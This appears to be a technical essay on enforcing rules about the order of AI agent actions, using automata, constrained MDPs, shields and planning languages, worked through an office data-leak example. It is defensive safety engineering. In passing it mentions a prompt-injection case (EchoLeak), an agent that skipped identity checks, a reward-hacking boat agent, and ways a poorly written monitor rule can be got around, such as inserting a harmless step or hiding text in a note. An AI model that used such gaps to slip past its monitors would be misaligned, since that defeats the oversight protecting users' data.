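# Enforcing Forbidden Action Sequences in AI Agent Plans with Linear Programs and Shields

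## Rules about the order of actions, and the planning models behind them

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as opening a file, running a search or sending a message. Most restrictions on agents apply to single actions, as file permissions do. Rules about the order of actions are harder to handle, but they are needed because some actions are harmless alone but harmful in sequence. Control engineers, security researchers and machine-learning researchers have each found ways to state and enforce such rules. One method computes a whole plan in advance with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear and which standard software can solve. Another puts a filter, called a shield, between the agent and the world to stop bad actions as they come up.

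Suppose an office agent that prepares reports is allowed to read a confidential file and to send messages outside the company. After reading the file, it must clear its working context before sending such a message. The working context is the text that the agent carries from step to step and could copy into a message.

A list of allowed actions cannot express this rule, because whether the agent may send depends on what it did earlier. Reading, sending and clearing all have legitimate uses, but a list that includes all three lets the agent read and then send. Removing sending would stop the agent from mailing even a report built from public sources, and removing reading would rule out the acceptable sequence of reading, clearing and sending.

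Computer security researchers worked on this problem long before language models. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a two-state diagram for almost the same policy, "No Send after FileRead", and names mobile code, such as Java programs, as a use for it. Schneider's version has no clearing step, so a program that has read a file can never send again. He connected such policies with the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs, because a rule that considers past actions can limit access more tightly than a fixed list can. Security researchers also speak of history-based access control, which Basin et al. (2012) count among the policies whose compliance can be decided from the sequence of system actions alone.

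Limiting the number of actions does not enforce rules about their order. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) argues that a sequence of individually acceptable actions can push the world into an unsafe state. Osogami is concerned with existential risk and proposes, as a baseline, a cap on how many actions an agent takes without a human. In the office example, a cap of two would allow the forbidden sequence of reading and then sending, but would block the acceptable sequence of reading, clearing and then sending.

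### The office example in numbers

The agent starts by either reading the confidential file (r) for a reward of 4 or searching public sources (p) for a reward of 1, since the public material is poorer. Either way, it then has material and three options. It can send the report (s) for a reward of 5, clear its context and keep a cleaned copy of the material (c) for a reward of −4, or stop for a reward of 0. Sending and stopping both end the episode. The rewards are invented and small enough to add up by hand.

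| Complete plan | Rewards | Value | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r, s | 4 + 5 | 9 | broken |
| p, s | 1 + 5 | 6 | kept |
| r, c, s | 4 − 4 + 5 | 5 | kept |
| r, stop | 4 + 0 | 4 | kept |

Other plans exist, such as p, c, s (worth 2) and p, stop (worth 1), but an agent has no reason to choose them. The most valuable plan breaks the rule. The best plan that follows the rule is worth 6 and starts with the action that gives the smaller immediate reward. An agent that starts with r can get at most 5 without breaking the rule.

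### The terms, and what each one adds

A **history** is the finite list of actions the agent has taken so far, in order. It is empty at the start, and after reading and clearing it is (r, c). The forbidden pattern is the ordered list of actions the agent must not complete. Here it is r followed by s with no c between them. Osogami states such rules over actions rather than conditions of the world because nobody can define or observe the full state of an open-ended environment, while the designers fix the set of actions in advance and the agent can observe each action it takes.

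A **policy** is a rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible next actions, in each situation. "Read, then send" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin between r and p, then send". A policy can use the whole history or only part of it.

A **Markov decision process**, or MDP, is a model made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety and security, use the same model for agents built on language models. The office has three states: start, material in hand, and finished. Every transition in it is certain. In a fuller model the public search might come back empty one time in five and leave the agent at the start. With x for a state, a for an action and R for the reward, the aim is a policy that maximises

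E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(xₜ, aₜ) ],

where E is the expectation over runs and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Office runs are short and always end in the plans above, so γ can be 1.

The three-state model doesn't record the fact that the rule depends on. Reading and searching both lead to "material in hand", but sending from that state is allowed after a search and forbidden after a read. A **monitor automaton** supplies the missing information. It is a finite-state machine that reads the history and records how far a forbidden pattern has advanced. In the office example, it records whether the agent has read the file and not cleared its context since. Reading (r) switches this memory on, clearing (c) switches it off, and sending (s) while it is on completes the pattern. Pairing each environment state with a monitor state gives the product model, in which "material in hand,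 uncleared" and "material in hand, clean" are different states. The current state now includes the part of the history that the rule depends on, so the Markov assumption is no longer a problem.

A **constrained MDP**, or CMDP, is an MDP in which the policy must also keep one or more expected costs under stated limits. Write Cⱼ for the j-th cost and dⱼ for its limit. The task is to maximise the expected reward subject to

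E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cⱼ(xₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dⱼ for every j.

In the office example, the agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever it sends while uncleared. Sending ends the episode, so a run can incur this cost only once, and with γ = 1 the expected cost equals the probability that a run breaks the rule. Limiting the expected cost to 0 makes the rule a hard constraint, which no run may break. A limit of 0.05 makes it a budget constraint, which allows violations in up to one run in twenty on average, with no guarantee about any particular run. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* studies episodic problems like this one, in which costs add up until the process enters a final set of states, but it assumes strictly positive costs at every step.

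A **shield** is a component between the agent and the environment that removes or replaces actions that would break a rule. After r, it removes s, so the agent can only clear or stop. After p, or after r and c, it removes nothing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two positions for the shield. It can come before the agent's decision and give the agent a list of safe actions, or it can come after the decision and correct the chosen action only if it is unsafe.

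A shield has to look more than one step ahead. It must also block actions that break no rule themselves but make a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, where the shield must brake while the car can still stop before the edge. In the office, an agent that has already read material can always stop before breaking a rule, so the shield can safely let it read.

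### Before the run, or during it

The linear program computes a policy for every situation in the model before the agent acts, using the states, transition probabilities, rewards and limits. Because it evaluates the first action together with all later ones, it can give up the larger immediate reward of r for the higher permitted total reward of the sequence p, s.

The shield checks proposed actions one at a time during the run and does not need the rewards. If an agent tends to read first, the shield allows the read and then blocks the send. The run ends with a reward of 5 if the agent clears its context or 4 if it gives up, compared with 6 under the computed plan. Unlike a computed policy, which protects only if the agent follows it, the shield enforces the rule whatever the agent intends, provided that every action passes through it and that it identifies each one correctly.

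*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) places both ideas in a wider field. It sorts safe reinforcement learning into three approaches: reshaping the reward so that the agent prefers safe actions, adding a second cost function, and blocking unsafe actions at run time. The office example shows the weakness of reshaping the reward. A penalty of 2 on the forbidden send lowers the value of the plan r, s from 9 to 7, but it is still the best plan available. A penalty of 4 would be enough, but choosing it requires knowing the other values, and a small change to the rewards could make that penalty too small.

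### Where the ideas came from

Of the three lines of work that meet here, only supervisory control dealt with the order of events from the start. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham studied systems that change through discrete events, and built the controller from a recogniser for the permitted sequences. Their survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) splits events into those that a controller can disable and those that it cannot, such as a machine breakdown or a lost packet. A supervisor maps each string of past events to the set of events that may come next, which must always include the uncontrollable ones. If the controllable events are an agent's actions, a supervisor is very nearly a shield.

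The survey also has a toy example that shows how little memory such a controller may need. A cat and a mouse live in a maze of five rooms, and the supervisor can lock every door but one. The animals must never share a room, and they must always be able to return to their starting rooms. There are 25 combinations of positions, but the finished supervisor has only two states and a table of which doors to lock in each.

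This theory dealt with which sequences a controller can rule out. In its basic form it had no probabilities or rewards, although Ramadge and Wonham noted that Markov decision theory could compute some supervisors. Constrained MDPs, by contrast, deal with averages and trade-offs. The standard book is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), in which a typical controller has several objectives. The publisher, Routledge, mentions delays, loss probabilities and throughput. For example, a controller might maximise throughput while keeping the average delay under a limit. Altman wrote the whole problem as a linear program using occupation measures, which count how often a policy is expected to use each pair of state and action. His constraints bound averages, and they can express rules about order only when the state includes a monitor.

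Shields came last, when Bloem and others proposed them in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and therefore routinely tries unsafe actions. They compute the shield from a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment, and require that it forbid an action only when the action could endanger safety. Könighofer and colleagues write that shielding fits the framework of supervisory control, with the shield as a high-level controller that disables some actions of a lower-level one. They also state that the guarantee is always relative to the model, so if the model lacks some feature that matters for safety, the shield will not protect against it.

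### What tool-calling agents changed

In a factory or a maze, the designer knows the events in advance, and each has a name. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a tool-calling agent as a large language model with a list of tools it can invoke by generating a tool call. This makes enforcement easier in one respect. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) points out that an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through its tool calls. The history worth checking is therefore a list of tool calls, which the surrounding software can record.

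The monitor automaton reads symbols like s, but a tool call is text with arguments such as an address, a file name or a message body. A component called the labeller has to decide whether each call counts as sending. If it mistakes an upload to a shared folder for ordinary saving, the automaton never receives the s, and the rule fails without raising an alarm.

The policy also now lies in the language model's weights rather than in a computed table of probabilities, so nobody can correct it entry by entry. A linear program can still produce a good plan for such an agent, but something else has to make the agent follow it. A shield is easier to add because it checks the agent's proposed action and doesn't need the reasons behind it.

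Attackers can also put instructions in text that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially crafted email expose sensitive data without any click by the user. Such attacks are a problem for any method that relies on estimated probabilities, because estimates from ordinary use do not describe how the agent behaves when someone is deliberately trying to manipulate it.

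Safeguards that rely on a second language model's judgement can also miss violations of a rule about order. Kamath and colleagues tested one of these, DynaGuard, on a simulated shop whose policy required the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. When a customer asked to return a digital camera, the agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without checking the customer's identity. Looking up orders is a routine part of the agent's job, so a check on the lookup alone would have missed the violation.

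## Writing a forbidden sequence as a finite automaton

The rule "clear your context between reading the confidential file and sending" doesn't spell out every case, but a program that checks it must give a definite answer for every history, including those in which the agent reads twice or clears before it has read anything. A monitor automaton provides these answers using a starting state, a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and action, and a state called "violated" that it never leaves. Schneider introduced automata for specifying exactly those security policies that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs.

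### From a sentence to a table

1. Choose the action symbols. The office needs r, p, c, s and stop. Each symbol stands for a class of concrete actions, so s has to cover every way of getting text out of the company.
2. Decide whether the pattern is contiguous or scattered. A contiguous pattern counts only when its actions follow one another directly. A scattered pattern counts even when other actions come between its parts. Confidential text stays in the working context while the agent does other things, so the office pattern r, s is scattered.
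3. Say what resets it. In the office only c does.
4. Draw the automaton, with one state for each amount of progress through the pattern and one for the violation. Fill in the next state for every action, even those that seem irrelevant.
5. Test it by hand on short histories, some of which should pass and some fail.

A history h₁, …, hₙ completes the contiguous pattern w₁, …, wₖ if, for some i, hᵢ₊₁ = w₁, hᵢ₊₂ = w₂, and so on up to hᵢ₊ₖ = wₖ. It completes the scattered pattern if w₁, …, wₖ appear in the history in that order, at any positions. If the pattern has a reset, no reset action may occur between the first and last of those positions.

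The office automaton has three states and starts in "clean".

| Current state | r | p | c | s | stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clean | has read | clean | clean | clean | clean |
| has read | has read | has read | clean | violated | has read |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

A test history is most useful when some plausible wrong version of the rule would give the wrong answer on it.

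| History | Right answer | Mistake it catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p, s | pass | a ban on all sending |
| r, c, s | pass | a missing reset |
| s, r | pass | a rule that ignores order |
| r, s | fail | a missing or misspelt symbol |
| r, p, s | fail | a contiguous rule where a scattered one was needed |
| r, c, r, s | fail | a clear that counts for the rest of the run |

Some of these histories cannot occur in the small office model. They belong in the tests anyway, because the next version of the agent may have more freedom and the rule will probably stay the same.

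### How many states a rule needs

A live state is any state except "violated". A single pattern of length k needs k live states, one for each amount of progress from 0 to k − 1, and k + 1 states in all. This count is the same for contiguous and scattered patterns. An action that isn't the next one in the pattern leaves progress unchanged if the pattern is scattered, but sets it back if the pattern is contiguous, though not always to zero.

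Suppose the forbidden pattern is two failed logins followed immediately by an account unlock, written f, f, u. The monitor's state is the number of actions in the pattern matched so far. If a third f follows f, f, the state should stay at 2, because the last two actions are still f, f. If the monitor reset to 0 instead and the next action were u, it would miss the violation. *Shifts of Finite Type Obtained by Forbidding a Single Pattern* (Chandgotia, Marcus and colleagues, 2024), a mathematical study of sequences that never contain a given word, uses the general rule that the new state is the length of the longest beginning of the pattern that is also an ending of the history.

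The automaton cannot have fewer states. Two histories can share a state only if they have the same set of acceptable continuations, which Chandgotia and colleagues call the follower set of a history. If one history has progress i and another has greater progress j, the last k − j actions of the pattern complete it after the second history but are too few to complete it after the first. The two histories therefore have different follower sets and need different states. This argument works for both kinds of pattern.

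The two kinds differ when there are several patterns. Suppose there are twenty contiguous pairs, each with a second action that must not directly follow the first. The monitor only has to track the latest action, so it needs at most 41 states: one neutral state, up to twenty for the first actions and up to twenty for the completed pairs. Merging the completed pairs into one "violated" state reduces the maximum to 22, but the monitor then no longer records which rule the agent broke.

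Scattered pairs require far more states. Suppose an agent handles twenty confidential files, and each must be kept secret from a different firm. Once the agent reads file 1, it may not write to firm 1 for the rest of the run, and the same rule applies to every other file and its firm. The monitor has to track which files the agent has read, and it needs a separate live state for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets. Two sets can't share a state because if only one of them contains file 7, for example, writing to firm 7 breaks a rule only after that set has been read.

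The number of live states depends on the second actions as well as the first. If the agent had to withhold all twenty files from the same firm, the monitor would need only two live states, to track whether the agent had read any of them. Adding a reset that clears everything at once doesn't reduce the number of states. It returns the monitor to the empty set, but all million sets can still arise before the next reset.

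A monitor that runs alongside the agent can handle a million states, because it can store them as twenty bits and update the bits as actions arrive. A million states are a problem for methods that list every state, such as a linear program over pairs of monitor and environment states.

### Other notations for the same rule

Few people want to fill in transition tables by hand, and several notations translate into automata. Regular expressions, familiar from text search, describe sets of sequences. Write Σ for any action, and let a star mean "any number of times, including none". The histories that break the office rule are then

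Σ\* r (any action but c)\* s Σ\*

Describing the histories that keep the rule takes more work, because regular expressions have no direct sign for "not". With N for any action but r, M for any action but c and s, and a question mark for an optional part, they are

N\* (r M\* c N\*)\* (r M\*)?

Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) argue in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* that regular expressions are inconvenient for this kind of work because they lack direct negation and conjunction. Conjunction matters whenever a plan must obey more than one rule. Temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "next" and "until", offers both. Its usual version for finite histories is strictly less expressive than regular expressions. For example, it cannot require an even number of sends, but forbidden patterns don't need that kind of counting. Brafman and colleagues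 use a logic that combines the two notations. In the worst case, the size of its automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though they say it is manageable in most cases.

Formalizing a rule can settle questions that the English leaves open, without anyone noticing. In one of their examples, a robot must have permission before it enters a restricted area, which leaves open whether a single permission lasts all day. Their expression repeats a block in which a permission comes first and an entry later, so every entry uses up one permission.

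Temporal formulas can also look backwards, which suits rules about what an agent has already done. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, attach a past-time formula to each action and make the action available only while its formula is true. The operator that matters most here is "since". The formula A S B is true if B happened at some point and A has held ever since. In the office only sending needs a restriction:

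send is available when ¬(¬c S r)

In words, the agent may send unless it has read the file and not cleared since. A program doesn't have to search the history to evaluate this. It keeps one bit m for the part in brackets, and after each action it computes

new m = r, or (old m and not c).

The bit is 1 in the state "has read" and 0 in "clean", so the formula yields the same two live states as the table. In general, the work per step grows with the length of the formula and doesn't depend on the length of the history. The twenty file rules need twenty short formulas and about as many bits. The number of possible states is still exponential in the size of the formulas, but the number of input features for a learning agent grows only linearly.

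Alshiekh and colleagues build their shields from Safety LTL, a temporal logic that describes the future using "always" and "next". The automaton for a Safety LTL formula can need a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's length. For a length of 5, an exponential such as 2ⁿ gives 32, while a double exponential such as 2^(2ⁿ) gives more than four billion. Varricchione and colleagues prove that past-time formulas can restrict actions in every way that such a shield can, if both have the same information. Using past-time formulas isn't guaranteed to avoid this growth for every rule, because the proof builds them from the states of the shield's automaton. If that automaton is huge, the formulas may be very long.

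A past-time rule also requires the designer to work out more in advance. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither run dry nor fill up. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The forward-looking rule states this directly. In the past-time version by Varricchione and colleagues, the controller may open the valve only at 93 litres or less and close it only at 4 litres or more. The designer has to calculate these limits from the flow rates. The tank can gain 2 litres a second while the valve is open and lose 1 while it is closed, so three seconds can take it from 93 litres to 99, or from 4 litres to 1. A shield derives such limits itself, but it needs a model of the tank. The office rule requires no such calculation, so the past-time formula is the easier choice there.

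The same paper tested its masks on two small simulated tasks. In one, a boat earns rewards for reaching checkpoints in the clockwise direction and can cheat by moving back and forth over a single checkpoint. A "since" formula for each direction of movement allowed only moves that fit the last checkpoint reached. With these formulas the agent completed proper laps, while an agent without them made as many anticlockwise moves as clockwise ones. In the other task, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party and must not give alcohol to children or serve a guest the same kind of item twice. An agent trained with extra rewards for keeping these rules broke them a median of 164.5 times. The masked agent could not break them, and it learned the job faster, probably because it had fewer actions to try.

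### Rules in a planning language

Planning software often reads problems written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. PDDL describes each action by its preconditions (facts that must hold beforehand) and its effects (facts it changes). A later version, PDDL3, added constraints on the sequence of states a plan passes through, but not on its sequence of actions.

Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2022), in *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, show a limit of this approach with a three-action example. Two of the actions produce the same fact, and the third uses that fact to reach the goal. The two possible two-step plans pass through identical states, so no constraint on states can accept one and reject the other. The office example has the same structure, so PDDL3's constraint syntax cannot distinguish r, s from p, s without an added fact that records whether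 the agent read or searched. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, agree that this syntax alone cannot express constraints on actions, such as a rule that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards.

Bonassi and colleagues therefore write constraints over the names of actions. They keep five operators from PDDL3 ("always", "sometime", "at-most-once", "sometime-before" and "sometime-after") and add "always-next" and "pattern". The name "pattern" is misleading for anyone who wants to forbid a sequence, because the operator requires a plan to contain the listed actions in that order. "Always-next" can require the action directly after every read to be something other than a send, but by its definition it also rejects a plan that ends on a read. "Sometime-before" suits the shop whose agent had to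 confirm a customer's identity before looking up an order, but not the office. Requiring a clear at some point before every send would block p, s, the best permitted plan. It would also accept r, c, r, s, where the second read comes after the only clear.

None of the seven operators expresses the office rule directly, but the method Bonassi and colleagues use to enforce them can be adapted to do so. They add bookkeeping facts to the planning problem and make the actions depend on them. For a "pattern" of length k, they add k facts that record how much of the pattern the plan has completed, and the goal requires the last of these facts. To ban the pattern instead, its last action is given the precondition that the fact recording the previous step is absent. The office rule needs only one fact, "uncleared". Reading adds it, clearing deletes it, and sending requires its absence, all in ordinary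 PDDL. Their translation takes polynomial time and does not change the length of plans. They designed it to help planners find good plans, but it works equally well for safety rules.

A counter can replace a row of facts. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) uses one for systems in which quantities such as speed change continuously between actions. When a user asks why a plan contains a certain sequence, the planner looks for an alternative plan that omits the sequence but keeps the same opening and ending. The counter starts at −1, and the first action of the unwanted sequence sets it to 1 if it comes directly after the opening. Each further action in the right order raises the counter by 1, and any other action sets it to 0. A precondition blocks the last action of the sequence when all the others have come directly before it.

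This bans the sequence in one place only, because the count can begin only while the counter is at −1, and the counter never returns to that value. In Sarwar's example, a car's original plan was to accelerate, decelerate, decelerate and stop, and the user asked why it decelerated twice in a row. The alternative plan was to accelerate, decelerate, accelerate, decelerate, decelerate and stop, which still contains the pair two steps later. This may be good enough as an answer to the user's question, since the plan changes at the point they asked about, but it would be inadequate as a safety rule. A ban that holds everywhere has to let the first action start the count at any time and has to fall back correctly when a pattern overlaps with itself.

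### Correct automata for the wrong rule

A correctly drawn automaton can still fail to prevent the harm if someone made a mistake in translating the intention into symbols. Using a language model for the translation doesn't obviously help. Huang and colleagues added one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems and had four reasoning models either plan directly or write the problem in a formal language for a solver. The constraints roughly halved the share of correct plans. The score covers the whole plan, so some failures may be unrelated to how a model wrote the constraint. Newer models may well do better.

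One mistake is to leave out an action that has the same effect as a listed one. Suppose s stands for sending an email, but the agent can also upload to a shared folder outside the company or put text into a calendar invitation. The monitor treats both as irrelevant actions and stays in "has read" while the text leaves. The labeller may identify the upload correctly, but the rule has no symbol for it. The notation of Bonassi and colleagues allows statements about all buses or all cities, so a rule can cover a new bus automatically, but someone still has to add each new kind of action by name. A cautious default is to count any unclassified tool as both a possible read and a possible send. Leaving out a legitimate way to clear the context does less damage, because the agent loses some permitted work but nothing leaks. The lists for r and s should therefore be generous, and the list for c should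 be short.

A contiguous rule fails differently, because one harmless step gets around it. If the office also has an action w, in which the agent checks the calendar for a reward of 0 and keeps its material, then a contiguous ban on r, s permits the plan r, w, s. This plan is worth 4 + 0 + 5 = 9, as much as the forbidden plan and more than the 6 of the best safe one. An optimiser will choose it without any intention to evade the rule. An agent built on a language model may do the same by accident, since it often takes several small steps between reading something and using it. Contiguous rules make sense where the harm comes from one action immediately following another, as with a valve that wears out if it switches too fast.

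The reset can also be wrong. If the cleaned copy that c leaves behind contains a confidential figure, the monitor still returns to "clean" and the next send leaks the figure. The same happens if the agent saves the figure in a note before clearing its context and opens the note afterwards. Varricchione and colleagues limit their method to settings where the mask can detect the facts that matter for safety. This case falls outside that limit because the mask detects that the agent cleared its context, but not whether the information is gone.

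The automaton can also track the saved note, but this takes more states. The monitor keeps one mark for the context and another for the notes. Reading the file sets the context mark, and saving a note while that mark is on sets the notes mark. Clearing removes only the context mark, and opening marked notes sets it again. This raises the number of live states from two to four, and each further place where text can survive may double it again. The faulty cleaned copy is harder to handle because a record of actions cannot show the fault. Either someone checks the cleaning itself, or c should not count as a reset.

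Finally, a rule may ignore an action's arguments, such as which file the agent reads and to whom it sends. If r covers every document, including public ones, the plan p, s becomes a violation and the best permitted value drops from 6 to 5, with no gain in safety. Using separate symbols for confidential and other files, and for recipients inside and outside the company, usually solves this.

Some rules connect the two arguments. A firm with twenty clients might allow its agent to send a client's file back to that client but to nobody else. The monitor then only has to track whether the agent has read no files, files from one particular client, or files from several. Once the agent has read files from two clients, it may not write to any client, so it no longer matters which two they were. This takes 1 + 20 + 1 = 22 live states, instead of one for each of the million possible sets of files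 read. If new clients can be added without limit, no fixed table is large enough, and the monitor has to store the names themselves.

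## When two permitted histories can be joined

The monitor automaton checks one complete history, but agents often work from pieces. A developer may test a routine once and reuse it in many tasks, one agent may hand a half-finished task to another, or a run may stop at night and resume in the morning. Even if every piece follows the rule, the joined history can break it when the forbidden pattern has two or more actions. Storing a little information about each piece makes it possible to check the joined history without going through all the actions again.

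### Joining before any rule applies

If every action is always available, an agent can follow any history with any other. The grouping of joins does not matter, and joining the empty history changes nothing, so the histories form the free monoid on the set of actions. "Free" means that two histories are equal only when they list the same actions in the same order.

In the small office example, the agent cannot send before it has material, so some histories cannot be joined. Histories are then paths in a graph whose nodes are the states and whose edges are the actions. One path can follow another only if it starts at the node where the other ends. These paths form the free category on the graph, and a free monoid is the special case with a single node. In the office, r, p or c can be followed by c, s or stop, which gives 9 of the 25 ordered pairs of single actions. The office rule removes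 r followed by s, leaving 8.

If the public search can return no results, p may lead to either of two states, so each edge has to record the result as well as the action.

From here on, we assume that the agent prepares several reports in a row with one working context and can take r, p, c or s at any time. The graph then never prevents a join, so any join that fails does so because of the rule.

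### Why a forbidden pattern breaks free joining

A prohibition permits every history that does not complete a forbidden pattern. If a history is permitted, so is every unbroken stretch of it, because a pattern completed inside the stretch would also be complete in the whole history. This holds for contiguous and scattered patterns, with or without a reset. The stretch must be unbroken because deleting c from a permitted history r, c, s can leave the forbidden pattern r, s.

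Now suppose also that joining any two permitted histories gives a permitted history. Let B be the set of actions that are permitted as one-step histories. Every history made of actions from B is permitted, because it can be built by joining one-step histories. Conversely, every action in a permitted history is a stretch of length one, so it belongs to B. The permitted histories are therefore exactly the lists of actions from B. Such a prohibition bans some actions outright and does not restrict the order of the rest.

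So any prohibition that depends on order means that some pairs of permitted histories cannot be joined. Call a forbidden history minimal if every shorter stretch of it is permitted. A minimal forbidden history of length k ≥ 2 can be cut in k − 1 places, and each cut gives two permitted histories whose join is forbidden. For example, the forbidden contiguous pattern f, f, u (two failed logins, then an account unlock) can be cut into (f) and (f, u) or into (f, f) and (u), and all four pieces are permitted.

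A lookup list of bad joins would be infinite in the office example, because (r, s), (r, p, s), (r, p, p, s) and so on are all minimal. Comparing only neighbouring actions misses (r, p, s), and comparing every pair regardless of distance wrongly rejects (r, c, s).

### Prerequisites behave the other way round

The rule "authenticate before access", by contrast, permits a history if every access has an authentication somewhere before it. Joining two permitted histories always produces another permitted history, because each access in the second already has its own authentication. But cutting a permitted history can produce a forbidden one. For example, cutting "authenticate, access" in half leaves "access" with no authentication before it.

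A rule that requires cleanup, such as clearing the context at some point after every read, also still holds when two permitted histories are joined. Removing the end of a history, unlike removing the beginning, can break the rule.

When agents share work, a routine that does its own authentication can go anywhere in a longer task, but an agent that takes over halfway needs proof that authentication took place, or it must authenticate again. If a company imposes both the office rule and an authentication rule, joining two permitted histories may produce a forbidden one, and so may cutting a permitted history into parts.

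### Segment summaries

Whether a join keeps the office rule depends on the monitor state at the end of the earlier part and on what the later part does from that state. A segment summary stores the second piece of information for every possible starting state. For a segment h, let F_h(q) be the monitor state after the monitor reads h from state q. If k comes after h, then

F_hk(q) = F_k(F_h(q)).

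The summary of the joined segment can therefore be computed from the two summaries alone. Only six summaries can occur in the office. Each is named after the shortest segment that produces it, so sr is the summary of a send followed by a read.

| Summary | From "clean" | From "has read" | A segment with this summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| identity | clean | has read | p |
| r | has read | has read | r, p |
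| c | clean | clean | r, c, s |
| s | clean | violated | p, s |
| sr | has read | violated | s, p, r |
| always violated | violated | violated | r, s |

The first five are usable, meaning that a run that starts clean can contain such a segment without breaking the rule. The next table gives the summary of every join of two usable segments, with the earlier segment in the rows and the later one in the columns.

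| Earlier, then later | identity | r | c | s | sr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| identity | identity | r | c | s | sr |
| r | r | r | c | **violated** | **violated** |
| c | c | r | c | c | r |
| s | s | sr | s | s | sr |
| sr | sr | sr | s | **violated** | **violated** |

Four of the 25 joins are forbidden, those in which the earlier segment's summary is r or sr and the later one's is s or sr. In each, the earlier segment leaves confidential text in the context, and the later one sends before clearing it. Every entry in the table is one of the six summaries, so longer segments never produce a seventh. Checking whether two logs can be joined therefore takes one lookup on their summaries, even if each log contains a thousand actions.

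Requiring every routine to leave the context clean would let routines be joined freely again, because only the table's rows for identity, c and s would remain, and none of them contains a violation. Starting every routine with c also works, but it adds an extra clear, worth −4 in the office, to routines that would not have needed one.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes*, use the same composition rule for a different purpose. In their processes, every visible move rearranges a hidden mode, and the effect of a path is the composition of its moves' effects in order. They prove that a memory that only counts moves loses information when order matters. In the office example, such a memory cannot distinguish r, s from s, r, because both contain the same actions in equal numbers. Their learning agent, which tracked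 order, needed three memory states in a test built around order and matched an agent that already had the correct states. Their moves are all reversible, but reading is not, because it leads to "has read" from either live state. The composition rule still applies to the office because it holds for any functions.

There can be more summaries than monitor states. With n live states there are at most (n + 1)ⁿ summaries, which is 9 for the office, where six occur. For the firm with twenty clients and 22 live states, the limit is about 9 × 10²⁹. A program doesn't have to list them all, because each summary is a list of 22 entries and a join takes 22 lookups. The monitor for the twenty separate file rules has more than a million live states, but a program can keep one small summary per rule and reject the join if any of the twenty rules comes out as violated.

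*Composable constraints* (2021) uses category theory to give a more general version of the idea, with examples mostly from quantum physics. It attaches to each process a constraint that the process satisfies, and requires the constraints to compose whenever the processes do. A segment paired with its summary has this form.

In the product model, the same repair amounts to deleting the violated nodes and the edges into them. Every path in the remaining graph is permitted, and paths can be joined wherever they meet. *Categorical semantics of compositional reinforcement learning* (Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu, 2022) defines this deletion for MDPs, removing a set of hazardous states and every action that has any chance of leading to one of them.

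Their theory also has an operation for gluing two models along a shared part. The glued model contains every state found in either model, so if one excludes only hazard 1 and the other excludes only hazard 2, the glued model contains both hazards. Excluding both requires taking the intersection of the models instead.

A stored summary is valid only while the rule and the labels stay the same. If the company decides that uploads to a shared folder count as sending, every old segment with an upload needs a new summary.

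### What a fixed list can and cannot enforce

A static allowlist permits a history exactly when every action in it is on the list. By the result above, an allowlist that enforces a prohibition also blocks some histories the prohibition permits, unless the prohibition only bans individual actions.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove directly for a small case that a control that looks only at the current action and the list can't be both safe and permissive. The actions a and b are both on the list, and the permitted histories are the empty one, a alone and b alone. The control has the same information about b at the start as after a, so it must either allow b in both places or block it in both. Allowing b admits the forbidden history a, b, while blocking it rejects the safe history b.

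The lemma is correct, and Zhu and Wang present it as a standard result. Their example is more restrictive than it needs to be. It forbids every history of two actions, including b, a, so a cap of one action per run would enforce it. The office rule is a better test because it permits s, r but forbids r, s, and no cap can do both. The lemma also does not apply to a list that changes with the history, like the action masks of Varricchione and colleagues.

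Zhu and Wang's practical example has nearly the same structure as the office example. An agent repairing a failed software deployment can select an unreviewed version, record a review of it and direct live traffic to it. The agent is permitted to take these three actions in that order, but not to skip the review. Zhu and Wang check each change to the agent's plan against the histories that are still permitted. They also tie each approval to the current version of the policy and of the relevant facts, so a change in either cancels the approval.

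Zhu and Wang tested this on 96 cases, half of which contained a violation. Their full system prevented every violation and completed all 48 harmless cases. A simpler checker, given the whole history and the planned continuation, blocked every forbidden order but missed 11 violations involving resources, outdated approvals or the evidence for a join. Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the model behind them, so the results show that the system works as designed but reveal little about how it would handle unfamiliar failures.

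### Banned pairs

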